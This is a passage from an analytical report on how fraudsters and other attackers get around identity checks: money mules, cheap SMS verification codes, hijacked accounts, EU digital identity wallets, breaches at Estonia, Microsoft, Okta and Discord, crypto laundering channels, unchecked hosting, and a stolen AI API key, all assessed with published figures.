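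The real increase may be smaller than 69 percent. Cifas introduced a new category for mule cases, and its director of intelligence, Stephen Dalton, attributed part of the general rise in cases to better reporting. Mules matter out of proportion to their number, because a thief emptying one account needs another to receive the money.

Some employees apparently sell access to their employers' systems as well. In a survey Cifas announced in May 2026, 13 percent of workers said they had sold a company login to a former colleague or knew someone who had. Cifas's headline described all 13 percent as admitting to selling logins, but the share who had sold one themselves could be much lower.

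A criminal can also deceive an account's owner into paying him directly, which he can do without her password or passport. British victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which the customer makes the transfer, lost £576.4 million in 2025, up 19 percent. UK Finance notes that some victims of investment and romance scams take years to come forward, so part of the increase may come from older frauds. Losses from payments that the customer did not authorise fell by 5 percent to £703.4 million. The average loss was about £2,320 when the customer made the payment, compared with £184 when someone else did.

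### The price of a phone-verified account

Many online services ask a new user only to enter a code sent by text message. An attacker who wants thousands of accounts can pay businesses with large stocks of SIM cards to receive the codes. In December 2025, the University of Cambridge launched the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which publishes daily prices for this service. The index covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* article that introduced it.

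The researchers found 17 sellers and ranked them by web traffic. From the ten busiest, they chose five that offered service of similar quality and published prices and stock that software could collect, according to beSpacific's *The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index*. The Jerusalem Post reported that the *Science* article used a year of prices from four sellers.

Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* reports that a code cost an average of 8 US cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, and 12 cents for Amazon. Codes for WhatsApp and Telegram cost more, which Bluewin links to other users being able to see the phone number, so one from the wrong country might look suspicious. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index gives a typical price of around 50 cents across all platforms.

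Prices varied even more by country than by platform. Codes cost nearly $5 in Japan and around $3 in Australia, where SIM cards are more expensive and regulation is stricter, according to Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts*, an automated news summary. Buying 10,000 codes costs $1,000 at 10 cents each and $50,000 at $5 each. Someone who needs only three accounts would pay 30 cents or $15 at those prices.

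Strict SIM rules may therefore discourage bulk registration, although the comparison cannot separate their effect from the effect of SIM card prices. They also protect a platform only if it takes the number's country into account. Someone who wants any Facebook account can use a number from a country where numbers are cheaper, but someone posing as a Japanese voter may need a Japanese number.

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial", but they cover passing only one weak check. The index records only the asking prices that sellers publish. It does not measure how many accounts the platform closes the next day or what it would cost to pass a document check, so an account that lasts could cost much more.

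### Hijacked advertising and cloud accounts

A hijacked advertising account comes with the owner's payment card and a record of honest advertising. In December 2019 Facebook (now Meta) sued a Hong Kong company and two people for allegedly tricking users into installing malicious software. Facebook said the defendants had used the victims' accounts to advertise counterfeit goods and diet pills, and that it had refunded the victims more than $4 million. Its security staff later reported that the software had blocked notifications that would have warned the owners. Cifas says criminals in recent British takeovers also turn off alerts, and change the account details gradually.

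When someone hijacks a cloud account, its owner is billed for whatever the intruder runs. Europol, the EU's police agency, announced in January 2024 that Ukrainian police had arrested a 29-year-old man suspected of using hijacked cloud accounts to mine more than $2 million in cryptocurrency. A cloud provider had told Europol about the compromised accounts a year earlier. Checking the account owners' passports would not have prevented the hijacking. It also would not stop someone who steals an API key, which lets software use an account without anyone logging in.

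### Controls after sign-up

Phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing login details, works because anyone who has the details can use them. A passkey or a physical security key avoids this. The user's device holds a secret and uses it to sign a request from the website, and the signature is valid only for the site where the user registered. An attacker who copies a bank's login page therefore collects nothing reusable, and the customer has no code to read out to a caller claiming to be from the bank.

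Google reported in 2019 that a code sent by text message stopped all automated attacks on its accounts, 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 percent of targeted attacks. Security keys stopped all attacks of all three kinds. People who bought security keys in 2019 were probably more careful than most, so their habits may explain some of the difference. Experts interviewed for Ofcom's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity* also thought that verification and multi-factor login could "dramatically reduce" unauthorised access to accounts, but this was an opinion, not a measurement.

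Criminals can also get text codes through a SIM swap, in which they persuade the phone company to move the victim's number to a different SIM card and then receive the victim's codes. Cifas recorded 38 percent more unauthorised SIM swaps in 2025 than the year before, and five times as many in the first half of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. The FBI received only 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025. They may be rare in the United States, or victims may report the theft that followed instead.

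Firms can also check again when a customer does something risky, such as making a large payment or adding a new device. British banks ask for a one-time passcode for many online card payments. UK Finance credits such checks with reducing the average loss from stolen card details, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of cases more than doubled, to 3.2 million, and total losses barely changed, from £432 million to £424 million. Criminals seem to have made up for smaller thefts by committing more of them, often after persuading customers to reveal the passcode. Card spending also grew, and total card fraud fell by about a third as a share of that spending.

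British banks also compare the name a customer enters for a payment with the name on the receiving account. UK Finance says this may help against scams that divert a payment meant for a genuine solicitor or supplier. The share of authorised payment losses from such scams fell from more than half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. The name check does little when the victim intends to pay the fraudster, and losses from these scams rose by 35 percent in 2025. Bank staff who ask what the money is for may do better. In 2025, branch staff who suspected a scam made 12,034 emergency calls to the police, which UK Finance says saved customers £58.8 million.

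None of these login checks stops someone who rents an account if its owner is willing to help. A bank is more likely to notice the renter from the account's transactions, for example when a student's account receives £5,000 and sends it on within minutes. According to UK Finance, banks stopped 70 percent of attempted remote banking fraud by value in 2025, up from 65 percent in 2024. That figure covers payments the account owner did not authorise, so it does not measure how often banks catch money mules.

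Limits on new accounts reduce the damage from false identities that pass verification. If a new customer can spend £200 a day and the firm discovers the fraud after five days, it loses at most £1,000. TransUnion suspected fraud in 8.3 percent of attempts to create an account in 2025, a higher rate than at any later stage, which gives firms a reason to be cautious with new accounts. An attacker can behave well until the limit rises, but that takes time and ties up an identity that could be exposed at any point. Published measurements of how much fraud such limits prevent are hard to find.

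Limits can also fail when staff are persuaded to lift them. Charles Parks, a Nebraskan, opened accounts with two large cloud providers in 2021 under several names and companies, and persuaded the providers to give him more computing power and defer his bills. He used more than $3.5 million worth of computing to mine cryptocurrency and never paid for it. The providers would probably have lost much less if they had made him pay a few small bills before giving him more computing power.

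## Reusable digital identities and the failure of a common provider

Banks and cloud providers put limits on new accounts partly because each has no history with the customer. With a reusable digital identity, one organisation verifies the customer and many others accept the result. The customer no longer has to photograph her passport for every firm, but a mistake or break-in at the verifying organisation can affect every firm that relies on it.

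### Logging in through an identity provider

An identity provider is an organisation that other services rely on to confirm who a user is. Google is a common example, because people can log in to other websites with their Google accounts. If the shopkeeper chooses this option on her server company's website, her browser takes her to Google, where she logs in as usual. Google then sends the server company a token, a short message stating who has logged in, which service the token is for and when it expires.

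Google signs the token with a signing key, a secret number that only Google should have. The server company checks the signature with a matching public key, which Google publishes. This lets the company detect a forged or altered token without seeing her password. To withdraw her access, Google disables her account and stops issuing tokens, although a service she is already using may keep her logged in for a while.

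The token proves only that she controls the account. Google may never have checked her passport, in which case the server company learns little more than it would from a code sent to her email address. Other providers check a user's identity before issuing an account. Italy's SPID works this way and has 41.5 million registered users, according to *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, an online tracker.

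### Showing a credential from a wallet

With an identity wallet, the user keeps signed credentials on her phone. Biometric Update's *Romania sets January 14 launch for national EUDI Wallet* describes the roles in one national system. The interior ministry, as issuer, verifies a citizen and signs a credential containing her personal details. The citizen is the holder, and a bank that accepts the credential is a receiving service, or "relying party". Another state agency is the certificate authority, which vouches for the keys the organisations use.

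Suppose a bank asks the holder for her name and date of birth. She approves the request, and her phone sends those details with the ministry's signature. If she had altered the date of birth, the signature would no longer match. The phone also signs a fresh random number from the bank with a key tied to the credential, so a copy of the credential is useless on another phone. The bank then checks whether the ministry has revoked the credential (cancelled it before its expiry date).

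The ministry does not have to take part in this exchange or learn which bank she chose. If she logged in through Google instead, Google would learn which service she was using.

The damage from a failure depends on where in the system it happens:

| What goes wrong | Who is exposed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A thief gets one user's password, or her phone and PIN | That user, at every service that accepts the login or credential | Disable one account or revoke one credential |
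| An impostor enrols under a false name | Anyone he impersonates, and every service that accepts the credential | Revoke one credential, once somebody notices |
| A chip or app has a flaw | Everyone who uses that version | Update it, or suspend the whole batch |
| An intruder gets into a provider's support system | Customers whose data or logins it holds | Shut out the intruder and replace the stolen logins |
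| A thief gets the signing key | Potentially every user and every service that trusts the key | Replace the key and reissue what it signed |

A stolen signing key is the worst case because the thief can make new tokens or credentials. A list of revoked credentials does little to stop their use, since the issuer has no record of them.

### The EU wallet at its deadline

The European Union's 2024 wallet regulation requires every member state to provide at least one digital identity wallet, free to individuals. Each wallet must meet the "high" assurance level, the top European grade. The deadline is 24 December 2026, two years after the first technical rules took effect, according to Mondaq's *The European Digital Identity Wallet Now Has A Timetable*.

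Most countries will miss the deadline for digital identity wallets. Italy opened its wallet to the public on 23 November, and only Denmark and France already had one (Biometric Update, *Italy opens digital ID wallet to public with legally valid driving licenses*). In late October, the online tracker listed Denmark's app as still lacking some required functions. Germany plans to launch on 2 January 2027 with about 40 partners (Liang, 2026, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’*), and Romania plans to launch on 14 January. Latvia expects to launch in the first half of 2027 (Daily Baltic, 2026, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*). The Czech wallet is due at the end of 2027, and Sweden's in 2028 at the earliest.

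A launched wallet may also lack independent approval. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reported that no national wallet was on the European Commission's list of certified wallets in November, and that an executive at the identity company Signicat thought the formal requirements might take until late 2027. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reported that at a testing event in late 2025, 74 percent of the tests between participants' systems succeeded, but only 44 percent of those against the EU's reference software did. If a bank cannot read a genuine credential, the customer has to prove their identity another way.

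A fault in some national schemes could already affect millions of people. Thirteen million Italians have activated digital documents in the government app that now contains the wallet. Its mobile driving licence also counts as an official identity document. Poland plans to offer its wallet through mObywatel, an app with 13.5 million users, according to Biometric Update's *Poland approves draft EUDI Wallet law, building on mObywatel*.

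### Who has to accept it

Private firms that must use strong authentication under a law or contract have until 24 December 2027 to accept the wallet. Strong authentication requires at least two independent factors, such as a PIN and a phone. The regulation mentions banking, telecommunications, transport and digital infrastructure, among other fields, but exempts micro and small enterprises. The largest online platforms must accept the wallet wherever they require users to log in.

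A shopkeeper in the EU could therefore use her wallet at her bank and at a large advertising platform. A big server company might have to accept it too, but a small one would not have to. According to Biometric Update, firms registered only outside the EU cannot sign up to receive wallet credentials, even if they serve European customers. Many foreign server companies will presumably keep relying on cards as a result.

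These duties do not require every firm to check identity. A service may not refuse a pseudonym unless the law requires it to identify the user. The wallet can generate pseudonyms, so the shopkeeper could log in to a platform without revealing her name. Using the wallet is also voluntary, and firms must keep other ways of logging in and proving identity. An impostor who cannot get a wallet can therefore still try the older check with a photographed passport, and probably will if that check is weaker.

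The older checks have a purpose, though. If the wallet fails, honest customers will need them, as Estonians found when their identity cards failed.

### Estonia's identity cards, 2017

An Estonian identity card contains a chip with private keys, which the holder uses to log in and sign documents. Close to 5,000 public and private services relied on the card. On 30 August 2017, researchers told the government that someone with enough computing power could calculate a card's private key from its public key and impersonate the holder without having the card. The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

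Infineon, which made the chips, had sold others with the same flaw around the world, and Estonia had been issuing affected cards since October 2014. Austria had cancelled some of its own certificates in June 2017 and informed other countries. The Estonian authority looked at the warning but decided it did not concern the Estonian card, according to Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*.

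Estonia released a software update on 25 October and suspended 760,000 cards on 3 November, 65 days after the researchers' message. Holders could renew their cards from a home computer or at a police office. By the end of March 2018 they had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95 percent of those in electronic use, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The government then permanently revoked the electronic functions of almost 300,000 others, most of which nobody had used online for a year. The authority knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

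The cards shared the flaw, but an attacker would still have had to crack each one separately. The researchers estimated that cracking one key of this length would cost roughly $40,000 in rented computing, or about $30 billion for 760,000 cards. A thief might have found it worth paying $40,000 to impersonate a rich person or a minister, but impersonating every cardholder would have been too expensive.

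Estonia also recovered quickly because it could suspend cards and update them remotely, while other countries had to revoke theirs. The chips happened to contain several cryptographic libraries, so the update could switch to a different cryptographic method. The damage would have been much worse without these libraries, according to the authority's review, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018). Some people switched to mobile-ID, a separate system on their phones, which gained 26,000 users for a total of 160,000. In *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw*, Schneier (2017) quotes a recommendation that Estonia depend less on a single identity platform and encourage several alternatives.

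### Microsoft's signing key, 2023

In 2023 a hacking group associated with China read other people's email by using a stolen signing key to forge Microsoft's login tokens. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but postponed the change, according to Duo's *CSRB Microsoft should refocus on security after cloud intrusion*. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in how Microsoft validated tokens, its email service for organisations also accepted it.

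The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the key and the flaw together gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account". A user could not have prevented this with a better password or a security key, because the intruders did not need to log in as that user.

They used this power selectively. The intrusion affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. Spies have reason to choose a few valuable targets and stay unnoticed. A group that wanted maximum disruption could have done much more damage before Microsoft cut it off.

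The intruders had been reading mail since at least mid-May. The State Department, one of the victims, noticed them about a month later. Microsoft first suspected ordinary phishing and discovered the forged tokens only on 26 June, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. Microsoft blocked and replaced the key within days, but it still did not know how the group had obtained the key when the panel published its review in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024).

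### Okta's support system, 2023

Okta runs login systems for other companies, whose staff may use it to reach their email, cloud servers and payroll. On 28 September 2023 an intruder got into the separate system that Okta used for customer support. An employee had saved the password for that system in a personal Google account, and Okta thought the password had most likely leaked from there.

Customers had sent Okta recordings of browser sessions to help its staff diagnose faults. Some recordings contained session tokens, which keep a user logged in. The intruder viewed files from 134 customers, fewer than 1 percent of Okta's customers, and used the tokens to take over sessions at five of them. Okta later disclosed that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of its main support system.

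The password manager 1Password, one of the five, reported suspicious activity on 29 September. Okta did not shut the intruder out until 17 October, after another customer supplied an IP address that helped Okta find the breach in its records. The signing keys appear to have stayed safe, which is one reason the damage was limited.

Recovery also depended on the customers. Cloudflare, which provides internet infrastructure, replaced thousands of logins after the breach but missed one token and three accounts that it thought were unused. In November the intruder used them to get into some of Cloudflare's internal systems.

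### Discord's identity documents, 2025

Discord, a chat service, asked some users for an identity document when they disputed a decision about their age. In October 2025 it announced that someone had broken into a customer service supplier's systems and might have seen the documents of about 70,000 users. The supplier Discord named denied that its own systems had been breached. People claiming responsibility said they had access for 58 hours from 20 September and took far more documents, which Discord disputed.

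A thief might use these stolen pictures at a bank or server company that accepts photographed documents, although nobody could log in to Discord with them. A check at one firm may therefore have made impostors harder to detect at others. Discord cut off the supplier's access, but it could not make the stolen copies unusable.

### How far each failure spread

| Incident | Known scale | Time to discovery | Recovery |
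|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 760,000 cards suspended, no known misuse | Almost three years after the first affected cards | Suspension after 65 days, renewals over five months |
| Microsoft | 22 organisations, over 500 people | About a month | Key blocked days after Microsoft recognised the forgery |
| Okta | Files from 134 customers, five with hijacked sessions | First customer warning after one day | Intruder shut out after 19 days, with some stolen logins still valid |
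| Discord | Documents of about 70,000 users | Not published | Access cut off, but no way to recall the documents |

Only the Microsoft case comes close to supporting the claim that one failure gives access to everything, but the stolen key worked within just one company's services. None of the four cases is known to have given an attacker a false identity that was accepted for a bank account, a server account and an advertising account. That may be partly because no single digital identity is yet accepted for all three. The EU wallet is meant to work at many kinds of firm in 27 countries, so a stolen issuer key could do more damage than the stolen Microsoft key did.

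Under the regulation, if a breach makes a country's wallets unreliable, the country must suspend them without undue delay and inform users and receiving services. If it has not fixed the problem within three months, it must withdraw them. Suspension would limit an attacker's time but would also lock out every honest user. Estonia took eight weeks to prepare an update before it suspended any cards. A government that followed the wallet rule strictly might have to suspend the wallets before people had anything to switch to.

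### What signed credentials improve

To check a signed credential, the bank's computer only has to verify a signature. This avoids judging from a photograph whether a card is genuine, the part of the remote identity check that did worst in laboratory tests. Forging a convincing picture of a card doesn't help, because a valid signature requires the issuer's key.

Reusable digital identities can also reduce the number of stored documents. A wallet user can prove that she is over 18 without revealing her name or date of birth. If Discord's users had been able to do that, the supplier would not have held the passport images it lost. Banks must still keep identifying details, so their records would remain worth stealing, but a list of names and birthdates is less useful to an impostor than a photograph of a passport.

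Finally, an issuer can revoke a credential in one place, and every service that checks its status will refuse it. By contrast, firms that never check with the issuer may accept a stolen photograph of a passport for years.

Revocation stops new uses of the credential but does not close accounts the holder has already opened. If an impostor used a wallet to open a bank account in March and the ministry revokes the credential in June, the bank will notice only if it checks the credential again. The ministry may be unable to warn the bank, because the privacy rules are designed to keep it from knowing where the impostor used the wallet. The same rules make it harder to notice one identity appearing repeatedly, as stolen names did in the E-Verify records of the North Korean workers.

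The regulation requires countries to be able to revoke a wallet at the user's request, when its security has failed, or when the user dies. The list does not include fraud by a genuine user. This protects a customer from losing her wallet over a dispute with a bank, but a fraudster caught by one bank may still have a valid wallet to show the next.

### Enrolment, recovery and the phone

If forging a credential is impractical, an attacker has more reason to obtain a real one. If a single enrolment replaced the three independent checks in the earlier example, it would have to accept no more than one impostor in a thousand to protect as well against an attacker who needs all three accounts. None of the three countries with a live wallet appears to have published the rate at which its enrolment accepts impostors.

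Enrolment methods differ between countries. Romania will at first let people enrol remotely only if they have a chip-based identity card and its PIN, and holders of older cards will later have to appear in person. EU rules let a country start from a login at the lower "substantial" level and add remote checks so that the two together reach "high". In Germany, critics fear that a clause in a draft law could bring back identification by video call, according to Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*. An impostor can look for the country where enrolment is easiest, because public services across the EU and the private firms covered by the rules must accept every country's wallets.

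The manufacturer can also be a weak point. Estonia found that the maker of its ID cards had generated some private keys outside the chip, so whoever generated a key could have used it without the card or its PIN. The police had to replace nearly 12,500 cards, according to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*. Again, the authorities knew of no misuse.

When the shopkeeper loses her phone, she needs a new credential quickly. If the issuer makes her enrol again, she may be without her wallet for days. If it sends a code to her phone number instead, a thief who has taken over the number can get a wallet in her name. Recovery therefore has to be about as strict as enrolment, or attackers will pretend to have lost a phone to get around the enrolment checks.

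A digital identity wallet puts documents that used to be separate on one phone. Thomas Lohninger, a digital rights campaigner, worries that the phone will become a single point of failure, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven*. Mediafax's *Portofelul digital al UE ajunge pe telefoanele europenilor* raises the same concern about a stolen phone, and adds that central servers and cloud backups could become targets in countries that use them. A thief with one phone has only one person's documents, and needs the owner's PIN, face or fingerprint to show them. The owner can also ask the issuer to revoke the wallet as soon as they notice the theft.

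An owner who cooperates has no reason to do that. She can unlock the phone for whoever is paying her or open the accounts herself, and each bank will receive a current credential with a genuine signature.

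## Payment and computing channels without identity checks

An attacker who can pay in cryptocurrency and rent a server without giving a name does not need a false identity or a borrowed account. The chokepoint argument's fourth premise is that no adequate channel of this kind exists. Whether a channel is adequate depends on the job. If a fraudster can rent one server through it but still needs checked accounts for most of the job, it is only a partial substitute for those accounts. It is a full substitute if he can finish the whole job through it, at a cost he can bear, before someone closes it.

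The channels also differ in their legal position, which affects who could close them:

| | Payments | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfully unchecked | Cryptocurrency sent between wallets that users control themselves | Hosts that ask for no name, chips rented from private owners, hardware the user owns |
| Ignoring the rules | Unlicensed exchanges and brokers, escrow markets for criminals | Hosting firms that knowingly serve criminals, some of them under sanctions |
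| Using someone else's access | Money mules' accounts, rented accounts | Hijacked machines, stolen access keys |

### Money outside the banks

A cryptocurrency wallet holds the secret keys that let someone spend the money in it. If an exchange keeps the keys for its customers, international standards require it to identify those customers, much as a bank would. If users keep their own keys, they can pay each other without a company in between. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) explains that its standards generally place duties on intermediaries, so they mostly don't cover these direct payments.

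Bitcoin's price moves too much for many business uses. A stablecoin avoids this because its issuer aims to keep each token worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar, and typically holds dollars or government bonds to back it. Stablecoins in circulation were worth $316 billion in October 2025, and about $156 billion of them changed hands in a day. The FATF has tried to measure how much cryptocurrency passes directly between self-held wallets, but blockchain analysis companies gave it figures too different to reconcile.

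Many exchanges also escape the checks that should apply to them. The FATF (2026) announced in July that 83 percent of the jurisdictions it surveyed had passed laws to implement the "Travel Rule", which makes exchanges send the payer's and recipient's details with a transfer. But in the full update, the FATF (2026) found that only 59 of the 149 jurisdictions it had assessed, or 40 percent, satisfactorily required crypto firms to hold a licence or register.

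### How much illicit money moves this way

Anyone can see the transfers on a public blockchain, but the record does not name the wallets' owners. Analysis companies therefore have to work out which wallets belong to criminals or to people under sanctions. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* estimates that illicit wallets received $158 billion in 2025, up from $64.5 billion in 2024. Chainalysis, a competitor of TRM Labs, estimates at least $154 billion, according to crypto.news' *Illicit crypto flows hit $154B as sanctions drive record on-chain activity*.

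The two totals are closer to each other than their components are. Both companies count a sanctioned Russian rouble stablecoin, but TRM puts its volume at $72 billion and Chainalysis at $93.3 billion. Without that token, TRM's estimate would be about $86 billion, roughly 40 percent more than Chainalysis's estimate of about $61 billion. TRM also attributes much of the year's increase to new sanctions and better identification of wallets, so crime did not necessarily more than double.

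Later revisions can be large. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year. The company declined to give Reuters details of its method, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. TRM leaves out crimes in which the victim paid in ordinary money and the criminal converted it afterwards, so its total is too low for many kinds of fraud. Both companies put illicit use at around 1 percent of all cryptocurrency activity.

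Estimates of laundering differ even more. Chainalysis says that Chinese-language networks laundered $16.1 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). TRM gives a figure of over $103 billion for Chinese-language escrow services and underground banking. According to a report republished by MEXC, a crypto exchange, the figures differ partly because Chainalysis excludes escrow markets, which advertise launderers and hold deposits but do not control the laundering.

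Even the lower figure is about $44 million a day, so moving $50 million, the estimated cost of training GPT-4, would add little more than one day's traffic to these networks. Their capacity is therefore unlikely to stop even a large operation. The greater risks to the attacker are that someone freezes the money or that a seller refuses it.

### Freezing a wallet without knowing its owner

The issuers of the largest stablecoins can block any wallet address without knowing the owner's name, after which the tokens in it cannot move. On 29 October 2026 hackers attacked Binance, a large crypto exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Tether, which issues the most widely used stablecoin, said it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes (The Paypers, *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*, 2026). *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu,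 2026) reports that Tether and another issuer, Circle, froze about $2.3 billion within hours, and that some of the wallets did not belong to the hackers. Freezes, like identity checks, can block honest users by mistake.

Tether says it has frozen more than $7 billion in total. Chainalysis estimates that stablecoins made up 84 percent of illicit volume in 2025, or about $129 billion. Subtracting the rouble token, which Tether does not issue, leaves about $36 billion. The total Tether has ever frozen is therefore about a fifth of one year's illicit flow in other stablecoins. The comparison is rough, because the same dollar can be counted several times as it passes between criminals. It does suggest that freezing is a serious risk for them, though most of the money gets through.

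Freezes work best when a theft is large and the victim notices at once. If an attacker earns the money from freelance work under a false name, no victim is watching the wallet. The FATF thinks freezes may push sanctioned Iranian groups towards stablecoins that nobody can freeze, and some criminal networks have begun to issue their own, according to AML Intelligence (2026). Stablecoins issued by criminals should be hard to spend outside their networks, however, because ordinary merchants have little reason to accept them.

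### The action against Huione Group

A buyer who doesn't know the seller's name has little protection against being cheated. Escrow markets use deposits as a partial substitute for verified identity. Their merchants, who sell stolen data, money laundering and other services to scammers, leave money with the market, which can use it to compensate customers if the merchants fail to deliver.

Huione Guarantee, which belonged to the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group, was the largest of these markets. It handled at least $31 billion in transactions after opening in 2021, according to RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary by Tom Robinson. US officials accused the group of laundering around $4 billion, according to *FinCEN Designates Cambodia-Based Huione Group a 'Primary Money Laundering Concern'* (2025). Their figure may be lower because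 they counted only the money they could link to particular crimes.

FinCEN proposed in May 2025 to cut the group off from American banks. *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025), issued in October, prohibits US financial institutions from holding correspondent accounts for the group. The market's customers paid in stablecoins and needed no such account, but others also acted. Cambodia had withdrawn the licence of the group's payment company, Huione Pay, by March. Shortly after FinCEN's proposal, the messaging service Telegram removed thousands of the market's channels, and the market announced that it was closing.

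The payment business continued under another name. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) describes how a company called H-Pay obtained a licence in June 2025 and had its signs on Huione Pay's headquarters by November. In December its customers rushed to withdraw their money, and a note on the headquarters door offered them a deferred payment plan. Cambodia reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence in April 2026. FinCEN expects another successor, so in June it proposed to extend the ban to any company that takes over the group's assets or business.

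The escrow market's merchants moved too. Huione directed them to a second market, which it partly owned and which handled $14.6 billion before closing in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. A competitor now handles $35 million a day. That is more than Huione Guarantee's average of about $21 million a day ($31 billion over about four years), though perhaps less than its peak. Telegram had banned the competitor's channels as well, but the competitor opened new ones, and Telegram has since decided to tolerate such markets.

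This resembles the earlier campaign against spam-advertised pharmacies, most of which found another bank. Closing Huione cost its owners a great deal and left some customers waiting for their money, but launderers who lost their place there could advertise elsewhere without a licence or a bank's approval.

### Where a name becomes necessary again

People usually face identity checks again when they convert cryptocurrency into bank money. Stablecoin issuers typically redeem tokens only for direct customers, whom they have identified. Other holders can sell their tokens through an exchange, which must verify their identity if it is licensed.

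The FATF describes an Indian exchange that noticed customers whose only activity was to deposit stablecoins, sell them immediately and withdraw the rupees. Several shared a device. The exchange and the Indian authorities traced the payments to Indians working in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, who were sending their wages home. The identity check at the point where customers cashed out therefore exposed new compounds, but it identified workers, some of them trafficking victims, and not the organisers.

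Informal brokers let people avoid these checks by exchanging stablecoins for cash or a bank transfer. The FATF calls this a "critical loophole". A buyer can also avoid conversion if the seller accepts stablecoins. North Korean organisations have reportedly used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and for copper to make munitions, so the goods can be bulky and expensive. The FATF has little data on how common such purchases are.

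For the accounts at issue here, the seller's rules usually matter more than the form of payment. A customer renting a small server may be able to pay in cryptocurrency without giving a name, but a buyer who offers stablecoins for thousands of AI chips still has to satisfy the seller's sales team.

### Computers that nobody checks

Some hosting companies ask for little more than an email address and accept cryptocurrency. This can be legal, because the US government never adopted its proposal to make cloud providers identify all foreign customers. An ordinary server is enough to run a website or control a few hundred accounts, and it may stay online for years if nobody complains.

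Hosts that knowingly serve criminals also ignore the complaints. One host that Noroozian and colleagues studied had so many suppliers that it could lose any one of them and keep operating. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned several such hosts in 2025, which makes it illegal for companies in those countries to do business with them. The US Treasury later said that one host had used a British front company to get around the sanctions, much as Huione's payment business had adopted a new name. These hosts depend on what ordinary providers will rent them, which rarely includes large clusters of AI chips.

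Peer-to-peer rental services offer more computing power. They let private owners rent out graphics chips by the hour, usually one machine at a time. A machine with eight Nvidia H100s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory (8 × 80). An open-weight model, one that anyone can download, needs about 500 gigabytes if it has a trillion parameters stored at four bits each, so one rented machine can run it. Training a model that large is harder because the chips on a rental service are in different buildings, connected only by the ordinary internet.

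No hosting company can switch off hardware that an attacker owns, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall a copy. Electricity limits how much hardware the attacker can run. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, which a small business could supply. The 95 servers that would cross the threshold in the November 2026 export rule need almost a megawatt before cooling, which takes an industrial power connection. The power company and the landlord will want to know who is paying for it.

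Hijacked computers provide less usable computing power than their combined speed suggests. Ten thousand home computers, each able to do 10 trillion useful operations per second, would together match 250 H100s running at the 400 trillion operations per second assumed earlier. But many home computers have no suitable chip, their owners switch them off, and their connections are far too slow for ordinary methods of training a large model. They are better suited to work that splits into independent pieces, such as sending spam or mining cryptocurrency.

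### The theft of METR's key

An intruder with a stolen access key can use models that he could not run himself. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, disclosed such a theft in August 2026. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in the app silently disabled its login check and exposed the server to the internet for several days. An intruder took a key stored there and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the model developer had given METR for free.

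The developer knew who its customer was, so a stricter identity check would have made no difference. Several things delayed discovery. METR's own tests often use enormous amounts of computing and produce odd errors, so heavy use did not look suspicious. METR also received no bill for the credits and could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

A customer who normally spends little should notice a theft sooner. A small Mexican company that usually spent $180 a month on AI said someone used its API key to run up a bill of about $82,000 in roughly two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). That is about $41,000 a day, compared with $29,000 a day in METR's case, but METR's intruder got more in total because the theft lasted about ten times as long.

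At a hypothetical average price of $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the $600,000 in credits would pay for 60 billion tokens. One copy of a model writing 50 tokens a second continuously produces about 91 million in three weeks, so the credits could have run about 660 copies for that long. The real number would be lower, because agents also use many tokens for reading. Three weeks at this scale could be plenty for a fraud that needs thousands of personalised messages.

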